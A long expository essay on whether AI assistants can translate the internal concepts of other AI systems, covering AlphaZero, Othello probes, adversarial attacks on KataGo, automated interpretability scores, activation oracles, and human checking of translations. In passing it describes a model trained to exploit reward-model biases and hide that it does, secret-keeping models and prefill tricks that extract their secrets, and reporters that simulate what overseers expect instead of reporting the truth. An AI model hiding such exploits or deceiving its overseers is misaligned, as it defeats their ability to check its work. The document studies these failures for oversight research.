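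The study gives little idea of how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could not learn, because the teachability filter discards whatever the student network could not learn. Many of the 97.6% of candidates that were rejected were probably noise or already familiar, so the share of AlphaZero's concepts that is unteachable is unknown and may not be small. The grandmasters also learned from examples, without a definition, so a correct move does not show that they had acquired AlphaZero's concept rather than a similar one that leads to the same move.

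### Black or white, mine or yours

A much smaller system shows how a translation can fail because it lacks the right words. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs, and a player flips any of the opponent's discs caught in a line between two of their own. Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves to predict legal next moves. The lists contained only the names of squares, and the model was given no rules or information that there was a board.

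Li and colleagues then used probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Non-linear probes did this well and linear probes did it badly, so the network seemed to store the board in some complicated form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than by whether it was black or white. With the old labels, the best linear probe was right about 75% of the time, compared with 62% for always guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game. With the new labels, a linear probe was right 99.6% of the time.

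Simple arithmetic explains the difference. Let m be +1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let s be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour is then m × s, with +1 for black. If the network stores m and s separately, no weighted sum of the two will give their product, so a linear probe cannot recover the colour. But anyone who knows m and s can multiply them to get it. The network had all the information, but the researchers had been probing for each disc's colour instead of whether it belonged to the player to move.

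Nanda and colleagues also checked that the network uses this representation. They pushed its activations in the direction for "mine" or "yours" at a chosen square, as if the disc there belonged to the other player, and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The push reduced the average number of errors from about 2.7 to 0.10. The match is still incomplete. Late in the game, the network often computes its legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable, so it probably has some shortcut that does not need the whole board.

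In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned similar features of the board, so the original result was not peculiar to one network.

This case should make people slower to call a concept alien. A failed probe can mean that the system lacks the concept or that the researcher has described it badly. The case is also encouraging for anyone who hopes to leave the work to AI assistants, because a fast assistant could be good at trying thousands of alternative vocabularies and scoring each one. But the researchers could score their probes only because the rules of Othello determine the true board after every move. Without the true board, they could not have known that 99.6% was a good answer, or that there was anything left to find at 75%.

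### A group that looks safe

In Go, a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group is *alive* if the opponent cannot capture it. Judging which groups are alive is basic to the game, so one would expect a superhuman program to be excellent at it.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent gets KataGo to form a large circular group, then surrounds and captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The opponent otherwise plays so badly that amateurs beat it. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and that estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

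A member of the team, a strong Go player, also learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The player won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried and failed to remove KataGo's weakness to circular groups. KataGo's developers had added positions with such groups to its training, but a new attacker still won 56% of games against the resulting program, even when the program searched very deeply. Tseng and colleagues then alternated between training attackers and a defender for nine rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final defender, beat it 81% of the time when the defender searched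 to a moderate depth, but did poorly when it searched more deeply.

KataGo's developer had suggested that the type of network caused the weakness. A convolutional network builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, so it might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is alive, one that fails on large loops. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program that used a vision transformer instead, and it lost 78% of games to a version of the same attack. They conclude that the programs fail to represent circular shape, a feature that amateurs pick up easily.

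It is unclear whether KataGo has a different concept of a living group or makes mistakes about the same one. Its estimate does collapse when capture is imminent, so the network represents capture in some form. The distinction may not matter much for translation. If someone found the part of the network that tracks whether a group is alive and labelled it "safe", the label would be correct in nearly every ordinary game. Players had used KataGo as a partner and analyst since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this flaw until a system searched for positions that would defeat KataGo. In the SmartVault, the system that searches for approved actions would be doing the same kind of search on whatever part of the predictor people had labelled "diamond is safe".

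The failure also fits poorly with the idea that ability is a single level. KataGo is far better than people at Go as a whole but worse than a competent amateur at one of the game's basic judgements.

### Orbits without gravity

The mismatch can also appear in systems that are not superhuman. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the orbits of planets and tested whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics. They used an *inductive bias probe*, in which they gave the trained model a small amount of data on a new task and examined how it extrapolated. A model that had learned Newton's laws should extrapolate in ways that fit the gravitational forces between bodies.

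The model's predictions were highly accurate, but gravitational forces did not emerge in its internal representations. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that this was true even for a model the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens, and that the reason was unclear. Similarly, Kepler described the paths of the planets accurately before Newton explained them with a force. Good predictions do not require the concept that a physicist would consider central, so someone looking for this model's equivalent of "force" might find none.

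Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on models trained on Othello. The models tended to extrapolate based on which moves were legal next more than on the state of the board. This seems to conflict with the earlier Othello results, but both can be true. A network may track the board and use it to predict moves, yet use something cruder when it has to learn a new task from a few examples. If so, finding a concept in a system and showing that it affects one kind of output does not guarantee that the system will rely on it elsewhere.

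Defenders of deferral could find some support in this study. Models that did better on the probe also did better when Vafa and colleagues trained them further on new tasks that depend on the same laws. Developers who want models that generalise therefore have a commercial reason to close this sort of gap, as *Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* predicts.

Biology is harder, because nobody has a complete list of the concepts to look for. Simon and Zou's InterPLM project (2024) broke a protein model's activations into separate features and matched many of them to known properties, such as the sites where a protein binds other molecules. Other features seemed coherent but matched nothing in the databases. Researchers likewise found features in Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, for known structures such as the boundaries of coding regions. An unmatched feature might be new biology, something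 familiar that no one has recorded for that protein, or an artifact of the method. Researchers cannot tell which it is from the activations alone, but they can often find out with a laboratory experiment.

### Do better models converge?

These are all individual systems, but there may also be a general trend. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that as models become more capable, their internal representations grow more alike, even across different designs and types of data, and approach a shared statistical model of the world. It is closely related to the natural abstraction hypothesis. If Huh and colleagues are right, more capable models should differ less, at least from one another.

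The evidence depends on how one measures similarity between models. One approach counts how many of each input's nearest neighbours are the same in two models' activations. Others, such as centered kernel alignment, compare the overall arrangement of all the inputs. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) argue that larger models can score higher on such measures for reasons unrelated to convergence. Comparing many layers and keeping the best match also raises scores. They corrected for these effects by estimating the similarity expected by chance when the inputs are shuffled. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the growth in overall similarity largely disappeared after this correction. The overlap in neighbours still increased with scale, but the distances between those neighbours did not match across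 models.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the way the correction handles the best match across layers may have removed the trend. They regard global convergence as an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that there is no consensus on what the representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, since models might share spurious correlations.

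The best-supported finding, agreement about neighbours, would be somewhat useful to a translator. If two models agree on which situations resemble each other, locating a concept in one gives a good idea of where to look for it in the other. But this agreement doesn't establish where the concept's boundary lies. Two models could both place a swapped diamond close to a genuine one and still differ on whether it counts as stolen.

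A bigger difficulty is that models can agree with each other and still differ from people. The attack that Wang and colleagues trained only against KataGo also won some games against two other superhuman Go programs, and human players have since used the method to beat several more. These programs share a weakness that amateurs do not have. For the same reason, an assistant built like the system it studies might easily recognise that system's concepts and miss the same things.

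### From games to values

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an undated essay, argues that the answer probably depends on the kind of concept. There may be no better way to predict what counts as a dog, a table or a person than by the features people use, so a system that has learned these everyday concepts has little reason to abandon them. A system that surpassed us at science would probably keep replacing theoretical concepts, since our physics has changed completely since the ancient Greeks while our idea of a dog has not. The essay also expects a system to form alien concepts when it invents them for some special purpose in a field that people have not yet organised for themselves.

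The chess results fit this fairly well if we add that a shared purpose can produce shared concepts. AlphaZero's concepts are highly specialised, but people had spent centuries playing the same game with the same aim. The Go results are a warning about the everyday kinds, because the essay's argument applies once a system can reliably pick out the thing in question, and KataGo seemed to do that for years when it couldn't.

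The premise is therefore wrong about when divergence begins. A modest orbit model lacked a concept that physics students learn, and the strongest Go program lacked one that amateurs have, while AlphaZero became easier to interpret in human terms over much of its training. The weaker claim that mismatches in today's systems cause limited harm fits this evidence better, but partly because these systems play games and predict orbits, and nobody relies on them to protect anything important.

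Every success here also relied on something outside the system to test the translation against. The rules of Othello determine the board position, a capture settles whether a Go group was alive, and an experiment can show whether a protein binds where a feature suggests. The grandmasters' answers were checked against AlphaZero's own moves, which was reasonable because winning games shows that its judgement is good. Whether the diamond is in the vault is also a matter of fact, though people may be unable to see it. Concepts such as contentment or consent have no score to check a translation against. People can compare a proposed translation with their own judgement in familiar cases, but KataGo's concept of a safe group would have passed that test.

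## How well do AI systems explain the concepts inside other AI systems?

In automated interpretability, AI systems describe and test what parts of a neural network represent. This is the closest thing we have to a trial of whether AI assistants can help map a new ontology. It is probably easier than the real task, because the explaining model is often more capable than the model it explains, whereas a future assistant may have to explain a system more capable than itself.

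### Explaining, predicting and scoring

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, set the pattern for much of this research. Leike is one of the authors, and OpenAI's summary of the project presents it as part of an effort to automate alignment research itself. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to explain all 307,200 neurons (single units) in the much older GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, the procedure goes as follows:

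1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the network and record how strongly the neuron activates on each token (a word or part of a word). They pick out excerpts where it activates most.
2. GPT-4 reads some of these excerpts, along with the activations, and writes a short explanation, such as "days of the week".
3. A second copy of GPT-4 gets the explanation and some text, but not the activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron will activate on each token.
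4. A program compares the predictions with the real activations.

The score is the correlation between the two. If aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the predicted one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, then

score = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²]

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

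Predicting a number for every token is expensive, so later researchers often ask for yes-or-no answers instead. In *detection*, the second model says which excerpts contain a token that activates the feature. In *fuzzing*, it sees excerpts with some tokens marked and says whether the marks are in the right places. One common score, which *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes out, is simply the share of correct answers:

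score = (number of correct predictions) / (number of predictions)

Researchers have largely moved from neurons to features, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They find features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites an activation x as a combination of many directions, only a few of which are active at once. Its training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, where x̂ is the reconstruction, h lists how active each direction is, and λ sets how heavily to penalise activity. An AI system then explains each direction as it would explain a neuron.

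### Why a good score can mislead

Suppose a feature fires on 1% of tokens, and an explanation of it correctly predicts 90% of the firings but wrongly predicts firing on 1% of the other tokens. In 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, the feature would fire on 100. The explanation would correctly predict 90 of those firings and wrongly predict firing on 99 other tokens.

| | Feature fires | Feature is silent | Total |
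|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation predicts firing | 90 | 99 | 189 |
| Explanation predicts silence | 10 | 9,801 | 9,811 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 189 positive predictions are right, or about 48%. The explanation looks much better on a test with equal numbers of active and silent examples. Given ten of each, it would get about 9 of the active ones and 9.9 of the silent ones right, for a score of 94.5%. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which describes a language model designed to be easier to interpret, still uses such a test, with ten active and ten silent examples for each explanation. The new model averages 0.866, compared with 0.565 for a small conventional one and 0.5 for guessing. A comparison like this can still show which of two models is easier to explain, but the 0.866 is not much help in estimating how often the explanations would be right in ordinary text.

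Counting correct answers on ordinary text would not solve the problem either. The explanation in the table is right on 98.9% of tokens, while the claim that the feature never fires is right on about 99%. Correlation is a better measure, but it also depends on the sample. If we count firing as 1 and not firing as 0, the correlation is 0.89 on the balanced test and 0.65 on ordinary text.

How much this matters depends on what people use the explanation for. When the feature fires, the explanation fits nine times out of ten, which is good enough for someone browsing through features. But suppose the explanation is "someone has tampered with the camera", and people use the feature as an alarm. If the second model applied the explanation correctly, tampering occurs in 189 places, and the feature fails to fire at 99 of them, more than half. The problem is worse for rarer concepts. If the feature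 fired on 0.1% of tokens and the error rates stayed the same, only about 8% of the predictions that it would fire would be right.

An explanation's score depends on the text used to test it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), scores were significantly lower on randomly chosen excerpts than on a mixture of random and strongly activating ones. The autoencoder's features still scored higher than the alternatives on random text, so the usual scores are informative, but they overstate how good the explanations are.

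### GPT-4 on GPT-2

Most of the explanations that Bills and colleagues collected scored poorly even on a generous test. Over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI considered most of those neurons not very interesting. More capable models wrote explanations with higher average scores, though GPT-4 still did worse than humans. The method also worked poorly on larger networks, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain. A defender of deferral can expect better explainers, but the systems that need explaining will grow too, and we can't tell from these results which effect is stronger.

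Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the best-scoring explanations more strictly. For each explanation, they had another model list words and phrases that the explanation covered and put them in sentences, then checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large body of text for places where the neuron fired and checked whether the explanation covered them. The neurons fired in 64% of the cases that their explanations covered, and the explanations covered 50% of the cases where the neurons fired. One neuron that supposedly responded to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

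These explanations were much better than random ones, which predicted almost nothing. But among the 300, explanations that GPT-4 scored higher did no better on the stricter test (the correlation was −0.1). Huang and colleagues trace the problem to the original test, which used five excerpts with the strongest activations and five random ones. For example, a neuron might fire only on "2000" but be given the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". If a share p of excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or roughly 5p for small p. If p is one in a thousand, the test would miss the error about 99.5% of the time, so an explanation that is wrong about half of what it covers would usually get a perfect score.

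The researchers also tested whether the network uses the neurons as the explanations suggest. A network that completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024" must represent the year somewhere. If certain neurons represent it, then replacing their values with the ones they take for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". On most tasks, neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect, so the network did contain neurons that would have passed the test, but the explanations didn't identify them. Even with these neurons, the researchers had to change hundreds to get a large effect, and they never found a task where changing one was enough.

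More than 30% of the explanations contained the phrase "related to". Explanations this vague are hard to prove wrong. For example, "pizza and related food items" may or may not include pasta. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium, which would reduce vagueness but make the explanations harder for most people to read.

These results are weak evidence about what present AI systems can do, because GPT-4 is an old model and single neurons were a poor choice of what to explain. The criticism of the test still applies, because a more capable explainer can still score well with a wrong explanation if the ten excerpts happen to contain no counterexample.

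### Good explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Features from sparse autoencoders may not solve the problem with neurons. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether high scores for such features show that researchers have found what a network learned. They took Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and made copies with random parameters. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the normal and random versions, sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to write the explanations and make the predictions.

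In many settings, the random networks scored similarly to the trained ones. The results overlapped in the largest model, but in the smallest models the trained networks scored noticeably higher. The similarity was not due to the test giving high scores to everything. When Heap and colleagues fed a trained network random noise in place of each word, so that the same word looked different each time, the scores fell to near chance.

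A network with random parameters has learned nothing about the world, so it has no ontology to identify. Explanations of its features can still be accurate. Any given word appears rarely in text and always enters the network in the same form, and a random network preserves some of that pattern. A feature that fires on the word "river" is easy to describe and predict, but it reflects a pattern in the text, not something the network learned.

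Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activations were spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread increased in later layers, as we would expect if those layers hold more abstract concepts. In random networks, features mostly activated on one or a few tokens. So trained networks seem to contain something more, and the researchers don't claim otherwise, but the standard scores don't reflect it. This is a problem for a plan in which thousands of assistants work to raise a score, because they could raise it by finding more features for single words, when the person who wants to protect a diamond needs features for abstract concepts.

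### Agents that run experiments

In the standard procedure, the explaining model reads evidence that somebody else has collected, whereas a human researcher would also run experiments. Bills and colleagues tried a simple version of this in 2023. They asked GPT-4 to generate possible counterexamples to its explanation, ran these through the network, and had GPT-4 revise the explanation using the results, which improved scores. OpenAI hoped that models would eventually form and test hypotheses of any kind, as an interpretability researcher does.

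More recent agents choose among several tools for inspecting a model. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) compare their method with two such set-ups. The first, from Cywiński and colleagues, used language models that keep secrets. Some of these models play a version of Taboo, in which they help the user guess a word but never say it. The auditing agents had five tools for examining a model's internals and five that use only its inputs and outputs. On Taboo, the best method that used internals found the word 4% of the time. Across the secret-keeping tasks, the best method that did not use internals was to begin a sentence such as "The secret is" in the user's part of the conversation and let the model finish it.

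The second set-up, from Minder and colleagues, is meant to reveal how further training changed a model. An agent compares the model's activations before and after the training and forms a hypothesis about what changed. Karvonen and colleagues tried it on models further trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports. The agent averaged 2 out of 5, which means it typically identified the subject of the training. A higher score required noticing that something was wrong with the model in general, but most of these models behaved normally outside their subject, so there may have been nothing more to find. Agents that never looked at the models' internals did only slightly worse.

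These agents can test their ideas, which addresses one weakness of the older procedure. But as with the Othello probes, researchers could grade the results only because they already knew the answers. They had planted the secret word or the bad advice themselves.

### Asking a model what an activation means

Another approach is to train a language model to take activations as input and answer questions about them. Pan and colleagues introduced this in 2024 under the name LatentQA. Karvonen and colleagues trained more general versions, which they call activation oracles. Each oracle is a copy of the model under study with a modest amount of extra training. It receives a question such as "Is this statement true?", with some placeholder tokens in front. At each placeholder, the researchers take an activation v from the model under study and add it to the oracle's own activation h:

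h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, so activations from different sources arrive at a similar strength.

The oracle trains on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, it answers questions about hidden instructions given to the model under study, such as to talk like a pirate. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, it predicts the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. Researchers can generate this last kind from any text without labeling anything.

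The oracles did well on tasks unlike their training. On Taboo, an oracle found the secret word 21% of the time from a single question, compared with the 4% above. On a task where a model secretly follows encoded instructions, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The best oracles matched or beat every other method on three of four auditing tasks. These are improvements, but Karvonen and colleagues say that the oracles often guess wrongly and give an answer even when their confidence is low, because they were not trained to express uncertainty.

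An oracle is also a working example of the reporter in ARC's report, and researchers have run into a version of ARC's problem. Most training questions are about a text, so an oracle can succeed by reconstructing the text from the activations and answering as any reader would, which is close to what ARC's human simulator does. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this a text-inversion confound and says it makes oracles hard to evaluate.

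Li and colleagues devised a test that an oracle would fail if it only reconstructed the input text. Researchers train a model on facts about fictional people, such as Maria Silva's favourite food. They then give the oracle the model's activations on a sentence that contains her name but not the food, and ask what the food is. Earlier LatentQA models did not significantly beat chance on this test. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues ran, open-weight models with full oracle training averaged about 14%, up from 5% without it, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The models under study answered over 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly. The oracles therefore recover at least some knowledge that is not in the text, but miss most of what the models can answer themselves. Part of the gap may come from the models under study, since their knowledge was fragile and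 nearly vanished when the questions were yes-or-no.

Newer work tries to fix these faults. *Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes better conversational training data, text written by the model under study, and activations from several layers, but predicts that these changes will only partly solve the problems. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies blind spots for particular concepts by comparing oracles that differ only in whether their training activations came from an ordinary model or from one trained to play Taboo. Such blind spots would be a serious concern for deferral. Karvonen and colleagues cite evidence that models explain their own computations better than a different model can, so the best available oracle for a superhuman system may well be a copy of that system, trained on its activations.

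### What a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, avoid a separate explainer. Their method, the Jacobian lens, ranks words by how strongly an activation disposes the model to say them, now or later. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the activation there would change the activation at the final layer, and average this over many positions in 1,000 prompts. If J is the resulting matrix, h is an activation, and W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activation into a score for each token, the reading is

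softmax(W × norm(J × h))

where norm rescales the vector and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging picks out what the model is generally ready to say, as opposed to what it happens to say in one context.

In one test, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy out a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the layers, the lens read "nine", and later "seven", although neither appeared in the output. The researchers also checked that the model uses what the lens finds. When they asked the model to think of a sport, the lens read "Soccer", and replacing that component with the one for "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". Earlier researchers had trained another model to exploit biases in its reward system and hide that it was doing so. The lens read "reward" and "bias" in this model during ordinary requests, but never in a comparison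 model without this training.

By design, however, the lens can only name concepts that have a single-token name. "Prompt injection" (an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads) comes out as two separate words, and a person has to notice that they belong together. A concept with no name would appear as loosely related words, or not appear. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't make sense of some readings, and could not tell whether these were noise, concepts without a single-token name, or content they failed to recognise. The readings also don't show how concepts are related. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" appear together, the reader has to guess the connection.

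The part of an activation that the lens can express never accounted for more than 10% of its variance. When the researchers sorted the remainder with a sparse autoencoder, they found mostly low-level features for grammar and bookkeeping, so the 10% figure does not mean that 90% of the model's ontology is alien. With the expressible part suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and classified text well, but did much worse at multi-step reasoning. The concepts it uses in deliberate reasoning therefore seem to be largely ones it can name.

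However, a model can act on a concept, even one with an ordinary human name, while the lens shows no sign of it. When Claude continued a story set in the past, it used the past tense correctly, but "past" appeared in the lens's readings only when the researchers asked when the story was set. Someone watching the readings for "theft" might see nothing because the system was handling theft automatically.

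Gurnee and colleagues note that methods that describe an activation in free text can express more than the lens can. One such method, a *natural-language autoencoder*, turns an activation into text and then tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. The method needs no human answers, so it is attractive for concepts that people lack. But it rewards text that helps with the rebuilding, whether or not a person would understand the text the same way. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that free-text methods are more likely to confabulate, or produce descriptions with no basis in the activation.

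### Coining new words

If an AI system has a concept that no existing human word fits, people could invent a word for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose new words both for machine concepts that people lack and for human concepts that machines handle badly. Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary, uses it in otherwise normal sentences, and trains only the word's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Because nothing else in the model changes, it behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

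*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) develops the method further. Each training example pairs an instruction containing the new word, such as "Give me a ___ answer", with one response that shows the concept and one that does not. The new word's embedding starts as a copy of an unrelated word's embedding, and training adjusts it until the model favours responses that show the concept. People can then ask the model what the word means.

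The model's answers are sometimes odd. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes a new word that stood for single-sentence answers. The model gave "lack" as a synonym, which no English speaker would do. When the researchers used the ordinary word in the prompt "Give me a lack answer", the responses became much shorter. The model had correctly described how it would react to "lack", but its description would mislead anyone who read it as ordinary English.

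I wouldn't conclude much from one example, but it shows how a description could pass every test with the machine and still fail to explain the concept to people. The researchers noticed the failure because they had chosen the concept and could count sentences. If the new word had stood for something the model invented, they might have taken "lack" for a helpful clue.

Creating the word also requires someone to choose examples. People can sort the responses themselves when the concept is a human one, but examples of a machine concept have to come from the system's own behaviour, much as the chess researchers took AlphaZero's concepts from the moves it preferred. People can then use the new word to ask for more or less of whatever the examples have in common, but they would still have to learn what that is, as the grandmasters did. New words can be hard for machines too. Zheng and colleagues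 found in 2024 that replacing a single word with a newly coined near-synonym almost halved machine translation quality on average.

### Concepts with and without a human word

Assistants are already useful for explaining concepts that humans have a word for, and the known faults look fixable. Researchers can test explanations on text where concepts appear as rarely as they do in real use, compare the results with those for a random network, and alter the activations to see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. An assistant could run many of these tests quickly. The results would still be too unreliable for anything as important as an alarm, but more labour and better models tend to help with measurable problems like this.

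The same methods can fail unnoticed on concepts that people have no word for. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2023 summary that a neuron might represent a single concept that people don't understand or have words for. Such a neuron would get a low score, and so would one that responds to a jumble of unrelated things. An activation oracle would still answer in ordinary language, because its training rewards only that. Better explainers might not help, because there may be no short description in existing words.

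People generally have words for the things they care about, so ontology identification needs only the easier kind of explanation if the system has its own counterpart to the human concept, as language models often seem to. But in ARC's example, a system forecasts society without representing any individual's preferences, so it has no feature for whether a person is content. An assistant would have to work that out from the system's other concepts, some of which nobody may have named.

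## Can people check a translation they could not have produced?

An assistant's translation is useful only if someone can tell whether it is right. Critics of deferral argue that people often won't be able to. People need an assistant's help most with concepts they can't map themselves, and for those concepts a correct translation may look the same as a merely convincing one. In ARC's SmartVault example, the direct translator and the human simulator disagree only when the footage fools the person watching it, so more watching won't show that person which one to believe.

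### The ignorant client

Wentworth gives a well-known version of this reply in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). The essay opens with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can draw them, but the client concludes that the task is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks that people who ask an AI system to solve alignment, like the client, would not know what they need, what to ask or whether their request makes sense, and that a better expert would not fix this.

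Relying on an expert can go wrong even if the expert means well. The expert might ignore a client's confused request, do what seems best and misjudge what the client wanted. Or both might wrongly think they have understood each other. A less scrupulous expert might deliver something that looks right and hide its faults. Wentworth also doubts that the client would find a real expert, because it takes some expertise to recognise one. With AI systems, this problem arises during training, since people who can't recognise good reasoning about alignment can't reliably reward it.

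In Wentworth's main example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has just proposed. A colleague with interpretability tools finds that the model is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss is glad that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, and trusts the answer. The colleague's description is correct, but the boss has missed that the answer has nothing to do with the action's results. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler than this.

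Engineers usually deal with what they don't know by trying things and fixing whatever breaks. This works only if someone notices the failure, and Wentworth's clients do not know that they have failed. Someone who has mislabelled a feature as "the diamond is safe" may likewise see nothing wrong until long after the diamond is gone. Better interfaces could prevent some misunderstandings, but their designers would have to know which ones to prevent. Wentworth therefore advises anyone hoping to outsource alignment to learn more about its hardest parts first, and expects even partial understanding to help.

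### People outsource work they cannot do

Commenters on the essay object that this argument proves too much. No one, including the head of Apple, could design an iPhone alone, but Apple sells iPhones that work. It is often easier to become confident that work is correct than to do it. One commenter adds that it was hard to put astronauts on the moon but easy to see that they had landed.

Wentworth replies that outsourcing usually succeeds for other reasons. The buyer may be able to do each piece of the work, the product may be standardised, or other experts may catch bad work that the client would miss. Patients easily mistake a placebo for an effective treatment, for instance, but other doctors have some idea which treatments should work. Patients can therefore benefit from expertise they can't judge, as long as the profession has reliable ways to test treatments. Louis XV of France could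 have paid handsomely for a smallpox vaccine, as one commenter points out, but nobody then had a standard way to tell whether a medicine worked. Ontology identification seems closer to medicine in his time than to medicine today.

A reviewer writing below the essay finds it uncharitable to the proposals it criticises. Like Leike, the reviewer thinks that checking an idea is generally easier than producing it, and that if it weren't, people couldn't recognise a human's solution to alignment either. But the reviewer sees a problem with training an AI system to explain its answers clearly. People can test its explanations only on subjects they understand, and they can't be sure its performance there will carry over to alignment. The reviewer concludes that a cautious laboratory, moving one step at a time, might still find the approach somewhat useful.

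The reviewer seems right that checking is often easier, but how much easier depends on the task. Someone buying an iPhone cares about things anyone can observe, such as whether it makes calls. But people want a translation of the SmartVault's predictor partly for cases where they can't observe what happened.

### Ways to check a translation

Suppose an assistant claims that a feature F in the SmartVault's predictor means "the diamond is in the vault". People who could never have found F can still test the claim in several ways.

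People can test whether F gives the right answer in new cases. If it is right in 3,000 randomly chosen cases, they can be about 95% confident that it is wrong in fewer than one in 1,000 cases of that kind, because a feature that was wrong in one in 1,000 would pass all 3,000 tests only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This is good evidence, and an assistant could collect it easily. But people must know the truth in every test case, so the tests leave out cases where everyone is fooled. The result also gives no assurance about cases found by searching for F's errors, like the positions that defeated KataGo.

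They can also alter F and see whether the predictor's forecasts change as expected. Suppose switching F off makes the predictor forecast footage of an empty vault. This fits the assistant's claim, but it would also fit if F meant "the camera shows a diamond". To tell the two apart, researchers could rig the camera to play an old recording, then switch F off again. The forecast footage should change if F stands for the image, but stay the same if F stands for the diamond, because the recording plays whether or not the diamond is there.

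Many people could follow this experiment without knowing how anyone found F. But someone has to think of the rival meaning and know a way to rig the camera. If the system can tamper with the camera in ways nobody understands, or if F has a meaning nobody has thought of, researchers won't know which experiment to run.

Another check is to ask several assistants for translations and see whether they agree. Suppose each of three assistants mistranslates 10% of concepts. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about the same concept only 0.1% of the time. But if assistants trained on similar data all mistranslate the same 5% of concepts, all three will be wrong together at least 5% of the time, and so will a hundred. The Go programs that lost to the same attack shared a weakness of this kind.

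Disagreement between the assistants may be more useful, because at least one of them must be wrong. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI systems work together to reduce a disagreement to a simpler point that a weaker judge can verify. Two assistants that disagree about a translation might do this by finding a situation that one calls theft and the other does not.

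Finally, people can look at what a translation picks out and say whether it is what they meant. This is probably the easiest check to fool, especially if the assistant chooses the examples. But the other checks depend on it, because someone has to decide which test cases count as theft and what should happen when researchers alter a feature. People can recognise a concept only if they know the relevant facts, though, and they may not know them after a clever theft.

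These checks are much stronger together than any one of them is alone. A wrong translation could still pass them all if it fails only where nobody knows the truth and nobody has thought of the right alternative, so it matters a great deal how many such translations there are.

### Errors that reviewers cannot see

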